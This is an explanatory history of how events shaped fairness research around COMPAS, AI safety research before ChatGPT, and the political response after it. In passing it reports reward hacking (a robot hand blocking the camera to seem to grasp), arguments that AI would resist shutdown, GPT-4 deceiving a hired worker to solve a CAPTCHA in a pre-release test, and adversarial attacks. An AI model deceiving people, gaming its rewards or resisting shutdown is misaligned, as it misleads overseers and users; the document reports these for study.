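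The effect of press attention is harder to judge. Kleinberg and colleagues use the "widely-publicized" report as the first of three motivating examples, along with online advertising and medical tests. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) says the investigation "helped propel" research on the subject. But neither of the large surveys counts fairness papers by year before and after May 2016. Fabris and colleagues report only a total for seven years, and Laufer and colleagues start in 2018. Without yearly counts, one can't tell whether the story accelerated an existing trend, as Birkland's theory would predict.

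The COMPAS story also focused attention narrowly on the kind of unfairness that ProPublica had measured, much as the Chelyabinsk explosion drew attention to asteroids of its own size. Laufer and colleagues found that most fairness papers compared outcomes between groups, few examined whether a procedure was fair, and work on accountability rarely addressed regulation. Members of the community complained that mathematical definitions had crowded out questions of governance.

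### A benchmark with the wrong labels

The 2021 paper *It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, argued that researchers should not use COMPAS as a benchmark. The team included Desmarais, who had told ProPublica that data on racial bias did not exist.

The objections to the COMPAS data concern every part of them. The data measure arrests rather than crimes, and they list the race an official recorded rather than the one defendants reported. A person's criminal history also depends on earlier decisions by police and prosecutors. A researcher who equalizes an algorithm's error rates on these data has therefore made it fair according to the records, but it may still be unfair to the people they describe. Others might still take the result as advice on how to run a court.

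The data also contained a mistake, as *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* points out. Measuring who reoffended within two years requires leaving out people whose records cover less than two years. ProPublica left these people out if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had, so the data included too many reoffenders. This inflates the base rates of reoffending but does not affect the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people who did not reoffend. Researchers had apparently been testing new methods on the data for about three years without checking it closely.

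A later paper, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), trained many models on the COMPAS data and found that individual models had very different error rates for each group. When it combined the models, the gap in false positive rates shrank to between 1.8 and 3 percent. This is not evidence about Northpointe's own score, but it suggests that some of the unfairness other papers reported, and then claimed to fix, came from which model they happened to train.

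A shared benchmark lets researchers compare results, which can bring a field together quickly but also make the benchmark hard to abandon. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges the objections of Bao and colleagues but still reports results on COMPAS, because the earlier method it improves on had used the same data.

### Other causes of the field's growth

Like ProPublica's story, "Gender Shades", by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, drew people to the subject. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 35 percent of the time and about lighter-skinned men less than 1 percent of the time. Laufer and colleagues found that the paper was the most cited in the cluster on bias in computer vision. It surely helped the field grow, but it cannot explain how the field got its own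 conference, since it was presented at the first one.

Data protection law fits the dates better. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in April 2016, a month before the story, and began to apply it in May 2018. The law restricts decisions made entirely by machines and entitles people to information about the logic behind them. It therefore gives researchers a good reason to study how to explain an algorithm's decisions, but less reason to study error rates by race. At FAccT, 26 percent of papers dealt with transparency, far fewer than dealt with fairness.

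The strongest rival explanation is the spread of machine learning into lending, hiring, policing and medicine during these years. Wider use brought more chances of harm and more researchers able to study it. Some of the field's central ideas also owed little to COMPAS. The most cited paper in the field's largest machine-learning cluster, by Moritz Hardt and two colleagues in 2016, proposed equalising error rates between groups and used credit scores as its example.

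### The five test questions

1. What existed before? There were eight years of papers, several formal definitions of fairness, a yearly workshop and an unanswered request from the Attorney General. Fairness in machine learning was a small subject more than a mocked one. What it lacked was a well-known case.

2. What did the event reveal? The public learned that a score could be equally accurate for two races and still make very different mistakes about them. Whiteacre had reported similar error rates in 2006. Even the conflict between definitions was not entirely new: the psychologist Richard Darlington had described a version of it for educational tests in 1971, and that debate had since died down. It was new to most computer scientists.

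3. What changed within two years? The data appeared at once, Kleinberg and colleagues posted their theorem within four months, and the conference first met after twenty-one. The story directly prompted the first two. The conference grew out of a workshop that was older than the story, so its debt is plausible but unproven. A joint fairness programme from the National Science Foundation and Amazon, worth up to $20 million, came only in 2019.

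4. What would have happened without it? The field would very probably have grown anyway, because machine learning was spreading and the workshop was already running. Someone would have found the trade-off again, since the algebra is elementary and advertising or medicine raises the same question. But it might have taken a few more years, and the field would probably have spent less of its time on error rates and more on other kinds of unfairness.

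5. Did the field move, or only policy? Mainly the field. Established researchers took up the subject, it gained a venue of its own, and a shared problem and data set made it easy for newcomers to publish. Policy moved much less. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges go on using COMPAS at sentencing, provided that they received written warnings about its limits.

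## AI safety before ChatGPT, 2000 to November 2022

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, people had been working on the safety of advanced AI for about two decades, at first almost entirely outside universities. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wanted to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at any intellectual task. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, the institute changed course in 2005, after its staff realised that AGI might harm humanity or even wipe it out.

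The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in the same year (Campos and Schiff say 2003). This gave the subject a base at a university, but only a minority of people at either institute had a technical background in AI. They argued on mailing lists and later on LessWrong, a forum that formed around Yudkowsky's essays on rational thinking.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these arguments to a much larger audience. He argued that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very capable system could pursue almost any goal, including a pointless one. Whatever its goal, the system would have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, since both would help it succeed. A small mistake in stating the goal could therefore be fatal, and people might not get a second try. The argument did not rely on data about existing machines,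 which made it hard to refute and hard to work on.

### Allies and money, 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, brought AI researchers and people worried about AI together at a conference in Puerto Rico. The open letter that followed called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. Its signatories included the founders of DeepMind, the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Signing such a mild letter did not commit anyone to Bostrom's conclusions, but it made the subject easier to raise at work.

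Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million that month. By July it had awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams, many of them at universities, out of nearly 300 that applied. In December Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and others promised $1 billion to a new non-profit laboratory, OpenAI. No disaster prompted the conference or the funding, which came from people who had read the arguments or knew the people making them.

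Personal ties mattered even earlier. Campos and Schiff report that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, MIRI's main donor, who became their first investor. The community worried about AI risk was therefore close to the leading AI companies almost from the start, whereas asteroid researchers, for instance, were never that close to NASA's budget office.

### Turning a fear into experiments

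In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues tried to present AI safety in a form that ordinary machine-learning researchers could use. Three of the six authors were then at Google Brain, one at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at Berkeley, although Campos and Schiff describe the paper as a product of OpenAI.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mainly changed how the problem was defined. Public discussion had been about superintelligent agents with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought such extreme cases invited speculation and imprecise argument, and that accidents could be discussed without them. They defined an accident as harmful and unexpected behavior by a system that its designers had built for a particular task. This definition covers office robots as well as superintelligence.

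They then sorted accidents by where the design had gone wrong, and used an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate five problems.

| Problem | What the robot might do | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | The objective ignores things people care about |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it sees no mess | The objective has a loophole |
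| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone along with the sweet wrappers | Asking people about every object costs too much |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | Some mistakes are too costly to learn from |
| Distributional shift | Use its office habits on a factory floor | Training did not resemble the place of use |

For each problem, the paper reviewed earlier work and proposed experiments. One problem was side effects. A designer can penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but there are too many such objects to list. A more general solution is to penalise the robot according to how far the room has changed from its starting state, but the robot would then also try to stop everyone else from changing anything.

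A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, which excludes changes the robot did not cause. This fails when the robot is carrying a heavy box, because suddenly doing nothing means dropping it. One could instead compare the robot's behaviour with a cautious routine known to be safe, and improve on that routine. Even then, the result depends on how the software represents the room, since a spinning fan might count as never changing or as constantly changing.

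Another proposal was to limit the robot's influence over its surroundings. One information-theoretic measure of influence is empowerment, which is roughly the amount of information an agent's possible actions can carry about its future situation. But the choice of whether to press a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as only one bit, so empowerment doesn't reflect how much harm an action can do.

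None of these proposals solved the problem, but a graduate student could program each one, watch it fail and try to improve it. A year later DeepMind released the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of tiny simulated worlds for this purpose. In one of them, according to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), an agent must get from one place to another without leaving its environment in an irreversible state. The same guide calls *Concrete Problems* a "landmark paper".

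"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" kept the older ideas under new names. It credited earlier informal discussion of "low impact agents" and cited work on how to keep an agent from resisting shutdown, both concerns of the Bostrom and Yudkowsky circle. The paper did something similar for a research question to what Kingdon called "softening up", in which specialists rework a proposal until others can accept it.

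*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the 2016 paper's five problems with real cases and argues that such frameworks leave out important parts of what goes wrong. The 2016 paper locates accidents in the technical design process, so it is less useful when the cause lies in how an organisation buys, uses or oversees a system. It also set aside Bostrom's motivating question of whether the outcome could be catastrophic, which let researchers work on reward hacking without taking a view on that question.

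### Learning from human comparisons

In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences", which addressed the oversight problem directly. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it, and a programmer normally has to write the reward as a formula. For many tasks nobody can write a good formula, although people can recognise good behaviour.

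The team showed people pairs of short video clips of the system's behaviour and asked which was better. A second program, the reward model, learned to give each clip a total score R that would predict those choices:

P(person prefers A to B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

If clip A scores one point higher than clip B, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73 percent of the time. If A scores three points higher, the figure is 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people make, and the system then learns to behave in ways that score well. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

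The researchers also came across a good example of reward hacking in an actual experiment, one that other laboratories could reproduce. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The judges rewarded it because the grasp looked successful.

OpenAI later used the method to train the language model GPT-3 to follow instructions. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of 383 safety papers, lists that work among the most influential in the field. OpenAI then used the same method in ChatGPT, so safety research helped make the product usable. That makes ChatGPT more like the ozone hole, which researchers could detect because of their own field's work, than the comet, which came to asteroid researchers as a shock from outside. Critics inside the safety community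 concluded that the field had helped speed up the technology it feared.

By then the leading companies had their own safety teams. Amodei and Christiano each led OpenAI's team at some point. Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, and Christiano founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. According to Campos and Schiff, power in the field had begun to move in 2015 and 2016 from MIRI to people like Amodei and Christiano, who were less pessimistic about making AI safe. They expected AI to improve gradually, which would leave time to learn from experiments on existing systems.

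### Four events that might have been the turning point

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, at the board game Go. Many specialists had expected that to take another decade. The match changed what people thought machines could do and made AI a matter of national prestige, particularly in China, which published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. It had little direct effect on AI safety, since it harmed no one and gave no evidence that a system had dangerous goals. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published three months after the match, mentioned Go on its first page as one of several signs of progress. Some of MIRI's staff later cited AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, which passed the best human players after a few dozen hours of training, to illustrate how suddenly AI might overtake people in general.

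Later in March 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Users taught it to post racist abuse, and the company took it down within a day. The incident fits Birkland's conditions better than AlphaGo because it was sudden, did some harm and became known to everybody at once. It gave companies a reason to fear embarrassment and researchers an example of what hostile users can do. But Microsoft could end the harm by switching Tay off, and most people blamed the users or careless design. The incident supported the case for content filters but did little to support the idea that AI might escape human control.

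OpenAI tried to draw attention to a danger in advance. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fluent paragraphs, but withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it to write fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers had called the decision a publicity stunt, and others objected that it kept them from checking OpenAI's claims. After GPT-2, researchers argued openly about whether to publish a model at all, a question that had seldom come up in machine learning.

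GPT-3, released in 2020, was about a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions. Few people outside the industry noticed, partly because OpenAI offered it through a programming interface with a waiting list. It mattered more to the field than the other three. Researchers who had been testing safety ideas on game-playing agents could now use a system that understood requests in English, and several of the people who had built GPT-3 later founded Anthropic. But outsiders could only send GPT-3 text and read its replies, so most academics could not examine its workings or retrain it.

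Government documents show which of these developments officials noticed. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, examined 63 AI strategy documents that the US government published or endorsed between 2016 and 2020. He read the roughly 2,300 pages paragraph by paragraph and recorded every event they cited. His definition of an event was looser than Birkland's and included technical advances, victories at games, military developments and experts' warnings. He called these "traditional" events, and called protests, scandals and disasters "transformative" events.

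Nearly 96 percent of the events in the documents were traditional. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, and only ten mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest. In a typical passage from 2019, the Director of National Intelligence praised systems that had surpassed people at chess and Go. The press had covered biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests and crashes of self-driving cars, but officials rarely mentioned them.

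Stephen Hawking and Musk had talked publicly about AI as a threat to humanity, but Schiff found that such statements were also "hardly present" in the documents, even though a warning from an expert would have counted on the larger, traditional side. AGI came up less than once per document on average, so he left it out of his list of policy problems. He included safety, but the documents rarely discussed its effects on people and often tied it to economic or geopolitical goals.

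Schiff coded the documents alone, and nearly all came from the executive branch, so his results are weak evidence about hearings or private conversations. But his later work on Congress is consistent with those results. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, found only 1,477 Twitter messages about AI from members of Congress from 2017 to 2019. He sorted the debate into innovation, ethics and competition with other countries, and noted that "AI safety" became a popular way to frame the subject only after that period.

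### Whether any event could have been enough

In October 2017, Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argued that people who were waiting for a decisive event would wait in vain. It begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. People look to others to decide whether there is an emergency, and when everyone is trying to look calm, everyone concludes that nothing is wrong.

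Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. In a passage that the blog Isegoria reprinted in *What's a fire alarm for?*, he says that the alarm makes it "socially okay to react", although it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door.

He saw no equivalent for AGI. Experts disagree about which achievement would mean AGI is close, and each achievement looks less impressive once engineers explain it. Experts also may not see it coming. The essay claims that important inventions often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to scientists in the field. One reader on the site MetaFilter replied that AI had the opposite record, having been ten years away for longer than he had been alive.

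Events since then have supported part of this argument. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test and making art as achievements that people once proposed as signs that AGI was near. Machines have managed all of them without general agreement that AGI was near. The article also distinguishes a fire alarm from a warning shot. An AI that tried to break out of a laboratory would be a warning shot, because it would reveal a danger without showing how many years were left.

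That distinction limits the argument considerably. A concern can become respectable without an agreed date for the disaster. Planetary scientists did not know which asteroid would hit the Earth next, but Congress still asked NASA for a survey.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts and has run large surveys of AI researchers, answered Yudkowsky in 2021. She accepted that fear of looking foolish can paralyse a group, but doubted that alarms are the usual cure. People often ignore real fire alarms, and they respond to plenty of dangers that have none. Evidence can build up gradually, and a person who openly says they are worried makes it easier for the next person to do so. If she is right, it is more sensible to make it easier for people to voice concern, for example through open letters or surveys, than to wait for a signal.

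The earlier cases mostly support Grace's account. The United States banned CFCs from aerosols seven years before anyone announced the ozone hole, based on a theory and a public argument. The "giggle factor" around asteroids had weakened before the comet struck Jupiter. Yudkowsky's account better fits the network managers of 1988, who had heard about weak passwords for years but saw that none of their colleagues were worried.

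### A topic that needed no event

Research on adversarial examples, a branch of AI safety, went from nothing to the mainstream in a few years without any alarm. In 2013 Christian Szegedy of Google, with colleagues there and at two universities, found that they could make a program mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. They called such pictures adversarial examples. In the best-known one, from a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, a program that had correctly recognised a panda classified the altered picture as a gibbon with 99 percent confidence.

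Goodfellow and colleagues had a simple explanation. Suppose a program scores an image by multiplying each of its n numbers by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who may change each number by at most ε will push it up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every change then moves the score in the same direction, and the total effect is

change in score = ε × n × (average size of the weights)

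A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains about 150,000 numbers. If the average weight is 0.01, changing each number by only 0.01 can move the score by 15, because so many invisible changes add up. Real neural networks are more complicated, but the researchers argued that these networks behave enough like this for the attack to work.

Thousands of papers followed, although no attacker had used an adversarial example to cause a public disaster. The work suited machine learning unusually well because anyone with a trained model could run an attack in minutes, researchers could all measure success in the same way, and each new defence became a target for further attacks. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, and broke six of them completely and one in part. Their paper won an award at another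 leading conference. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that research on attacks and defences forms its own cluster within the safety literature.

The comparison with adversarial examples is not quite fair to the rest of the field, because they were never a fringe concern. Prominent researchers introduced the topic, and it concerned programs that already existed, whereas nobody could run experiments on Bostrom's superintelligence. Still, the topic shows that machine-learning researchers needed a failure they could reproduce, not a frightening event, to take a safety problem seriously. *Concrete Problems* had also tried to give them such failures.

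### How respectable the field was by 2022

The best argument that the field had earned its standing before ChatGPT is that people outside it used its results. Learning from human comparisons became a standard training method, and researchers with no interest in Bostrom adopted the vocabulary of *Concrete Problems*. Russell opened a centre for the subject at Berkeley in 2016, and by then a student could write a doctorate on it under a famous supervisor. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the number of safety papers had been growing since 2016. AI Watch, a volunteer database of people in the field, lists 257 positions that began in 2014, 627 in 2016 and 931 in 2021, though its records are incomplete and show only a general trend.

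But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh define safety very broadly. They sorted the papers in their review into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, an old engineering problem, while the topics closest to Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's concerns, such as agents that resist correction or rewrite their own code, fell into the smallest group, "undesirable behavior". The review mostly excluded preprints and forum posts, where much of that work appeared, so it is a better measure of what journals and conferences accepted than of how much research was done. Research on these concerns was also still a small part of the programme at the main machine-learning conferences.

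David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, likens their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Researchers outside universities had also chosen not to publish at the usual conferences. When Krueger asked them why, they told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy.

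*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of this separate world. It describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge, which drew on effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time) and on the study of risks to humanity's survival. The paper examines four of the community's activities, which supported one another: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. For example, a student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus club, get career advice from the same network, take a job at an AI company, and then post research on the community's forum.

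The field's money came from the same circle. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, had given the field about $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried added large grants through the FTX Future Fund. When donors, forecasters and researchers share so many assumptions, growth in their numbers shows that the community could recruit and pay people, but it is much weaker evidence that they persuaded anyone outside it. Relying on these donors was also risky. Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, nineteen days before the release of ChatGPT, and his fund ended with it.

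Some of this has an innocent explanation. Campos and Schiff, one of whom runs a non-profit that works on AI risk, point out that the community existed before there were courses, degrees or established experts in its subject, so it had to train and judge people itself. Spafford had met a similar obstacle in computer security, where journals built for military research did not readily accept practical work. The network also did not prevent good research, since it produced the 2017 paper, whose method anyone could test.

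Ahmed and colleagues are more convincing about the field's wider claims than about its methods. The finding that a robot blocked the camera is the same whoever paid for the experiment. But no experiment before 2022 could show how likely a catastrophe was, and on that question the community relied mainly on its own forecasts and arguments. By November 2022 a researcher could study reward hacking or human feedback without losing standing, but was still likely to lose it by saying in the same department that AI might end humanity.

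## ChatGPT and the political response, November 2022 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". It had a million users within five days and, by one widely quoted estimate, 100 million by the end of January. Eleven months after the release, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration in England warning that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, intentionally or not. Few politicians had said anything similar before. By early 2025, the American and British governments, which had led this effort, were talking mostly about growth and national security.

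### ChatGPT against Birkland's definition

*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) calls ChatGPT's launch a focusing event and cites Birkland for the idea. The launch meets some of Birkland's conditions better than others.

The launch was sudden for the public, but OpenAI chose the date, whereas Birkland uses "focusing event" for events that none of the main players controls. Rauchfleisch and colleagues describe the launch as a carefully staged "media event" in the tradition of Apple's product presentations. That probably overstates the planning, because people who worked on ChatGPT later told reporters that its popularity surprised them.

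Whether ChatGPT's release was a rare event is harder to judge. Companies launch software all the time, and OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E, had attracted much less discussion. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT attracted more because text matters to more jobs than pictures do, machine-written text is harder to spot, and Microsoft lent ChatGPT prestige by building it into Microsoft products. The last reason can't explain the early excitement, since Microsoft didn't add a chatbot to its Bing search engine until February 2023.

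The launch of ChatGPT did no sudden harm, so it could qualify as a focusing event only by revealing possible harm. A teacher or copywriter who tried it could see within minutes that it might write a pupil's essay or take over paid work, and those harms would fall on definable groups. But nobody could see a risk of extinction by using the chatbot, and that risk would fall on everyone rather than on a definable group. The launch was therefore closer to a focusing event for the future of work than for AI safety.

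Politicians and the public learned of ChatGPT at the same time and could try it on the same day. Specialists had a head start because they had been using GPT-3 for two years.

Growing attention to a problem is usually negative, according to Birkland, but most early studies of ChatGPT found that people on Twitter were positive or neutral. Rauchfleisch and colleagues analysed 3.8 million messages posted by 1.6 million people in 117 countries during ChatGPT's first two months. People with programming or mathematical jobs tended to comment early and favourably, while those whose jobs centred on writing tended to join later and be more sceptical. The discussion grew more critical mainly because sceptics joined it, and few early enthusiasts changed their minds. But the data end on 1 February 2023, before the public letters about AI risk, so they can't show whether those letters persuaded anyone.

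### A demonstration that became a symbol

A demonstration changes what people believe is possible, whereas a symbol, in Kingdon's sense, makes concrete something they already vaguely feel. ChatGPT began as a demonstration of what a machine could do. Unlike the comet that hit Jupiter, it did not show the danger itself, so someone still had to argue that this ability was dangerous.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges one of the main forms of that argument, the claim that capable systems will tend to seek power, and concludes that political concern about extinction now needs a stronger argument.

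Birkland has come to think that large events become symbols over time, and that people then give them whatever meaning suits their goals. This happened quickly with ChatGPT. Safety researchers took it as a sign that they might have less time than they had thought, investors saw a new industry, and governments saw a contest with rival countries.

ChatGPT showed that a computer could hold a conversation, which anyone could check and no election can reverse, but what AI symbolizes can change when new people take office. If politicians were mainly reacting to AI as a symbol of danger, their commitments should have weakened once it came to stand for national strength, and many of those commitments did weaken.

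### From the release to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while the previous model had scored in the bottom tenth. A later reanalysis put GPT-4's score lower, but the improvement was still large. Together, the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 looked like a trend, as the two plane crashes did in Kingdon's example.

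Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center test whether the model could copy itself or acquire resources. It did poorly at both, but in one exercise it persuaded a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. The centre had worried about such abilities since before ChatGPT, but had lacked a system worth testing.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, founder of the Montreal institute Mila, signed it on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Musk also signed, although he had set up a new AI company, xAI, earlier in March. The letter eventually collected almost 32,000 signatures, but no leading laboratory announced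 a pause.

The institute had also organised the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, and its letter quoted the Asilomar principles, guidelines from its 2017 conference. It was already rich when ChatGPT was released, because the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin had given it more than $600 million in 2021. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* dates the gift to 2024, which is when the press reported it.

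Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May. Hinton, then 75, said he wanted to speak about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. He had thought that machines more intelligent than people were thirty to fifty years away or more, but he no longer believed it.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit founded in 2022, published the next statement, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning* (2023) noted that Hinton's name was at the top. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also listed Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as signatories. Hinton and Bengio, two of the three best-known pioneers of neural networks, were now saying in public what had embarrassed most academics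 a year earlier, though the third, LeCun, did not sign.

In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety promises from seven companies, and on 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any known model had used, and to share the results of their safety tests. It also dealt with discrimination, jobs and privacy. Many of these parts drew on the White House's nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, released in October 2022, before ChatGPT (Best, Robles and Mallinson, 2024, *The future of AI politics, policy, and business*).

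On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* counts it among the first international initiatives on generative AI, along with a G7 process that began in Hiroshima that year and reports by the OECD. The summit commissioned an international scientific report on AI risks, chaired by Bengio.

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, around the time of the summit. As with the asteroid survey, a proposal already existed when politicians wanted one. In 2021, Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had proposed that governments learn to measure and monitor AI systems themselves.

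### A sense of crisis in Britain

Britain changed its tone more than any other country. In March 2023 the government published a plan to leave AI to existing regulators, with no new law. In May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". Two weeks later he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

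Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, attributes the change to a perceived crisis. New models led to widespread talk of a threat to humanity, and the government responded by changing how it governed AI. Her explanation depends on the belief that there was a crisis, not on whether the threat was real. It also helps explain how a product launch could have some of the effects of a disaster.

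But the change was mainly in attention, staff and money, including £100 million for a taskforce that became the safety institute. The government kept its March plan and passed no law on advanced models. Britain's 2021 AI strategy had already promised to take the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI seriously. Another of Sunak's stated aims was to make Britain the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, an attractive role for a country that had recently left the European Union.

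In an earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, Cheung (2024) worried that talk of extinction pushed other concerns aside. She wanted regulators to look at what happens to journalism, film and public debate when software replaces the people in them. She also repeated industry critic Meredith Whittaker's question about why developers don't stop if they think their technology is so dangerous.

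### Did the signatories matter more than the product?

Arguably, the letters and Hinton's departure made the concern respectable, and ChatGPT only happened to come first. The timing gives this view some support. For almost four months after ChatGPT's release, people talked mostly about what it could do and whose jobs it might take, and talk of extinction spread after the pause letter. The concern was also harder for ministers to dismiss when it came from two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, than when it came from an online forum.

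The signatories also saw their own role this way. The preamble to the May statement, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), says that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to make this easier. Katja Grace had given much the same advice in her reply to Yudkowsky two years earlier. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, gave Vincent a simpler reason in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

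But earlier warnings from prominent people had left hardly any trace in the American government documents that Schiff read. Some of the difference is because the 2015 letter, which Hinton and Bengio both signed, was much milder, but Musk and Hawking had used strong language. By 2023 the people reading the warnings had used the technology themselves.

The models also changed the signatories' minds. Bengio has said that ChatGPT made him reconsider how soon machines might match people. Hinton was also impressed by unreleased Google systems, so he might have spoken out even if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, though probably to a smaller audience.

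ChatGPT and the warnings therefore had different effects. Without the warnings, ChatGPT would probably have led to rules on privacy, copyright and employment. A hint of this came at the end of March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks on privacy grounds.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), a Swedish study, shows both the influence of researchers and its limits. It collected 74 opinion articles about AI published in leading newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians only 14. In an earlier debate about computers and robots, Swedish voters had taken their views from the political parties. But from 2022 onwards the articles put more emphasis on short-term risks, so concern about extinction did not displace other concerns, at least in Sweden. Timnit Gebru, co-author of "Gender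 Shades", and her colleagues had answered the pause letter by calling for attention to harms that were already happening.

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, although Bruinsma and colleagues describe the Commission as moving swiftly to regulate AI in response to these debates. The release did lead legislators to add much fuller rules for general-purpose models before they passed the act in 2024.

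### What the companies gained

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, also treat ChatGPT as a focusing event, but they think it mainly helped large technology companies. They explain this using Kingdon's streams. In the problem stream, they argue, the companies hire leading researchers, fund academic work and buy much of the advertising that newspapers depend on. In the policy stream, the companies own the infrastructure, so solutions that use their products look cheap and practical. The companies influence the politics stream through lobbying, political donations and jobs for former officials.

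If they are right, Kingdon's assumption that the streams are mostly independent no longer holds, because the same companies are active in all of them. These companies also help create the event. Unlike an oil spill, the release of ChatGPT was planned, and less than six months later, in May 2023, Altman, whose company had released it, told a Senate committee that advanced models should need a licence. The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy.

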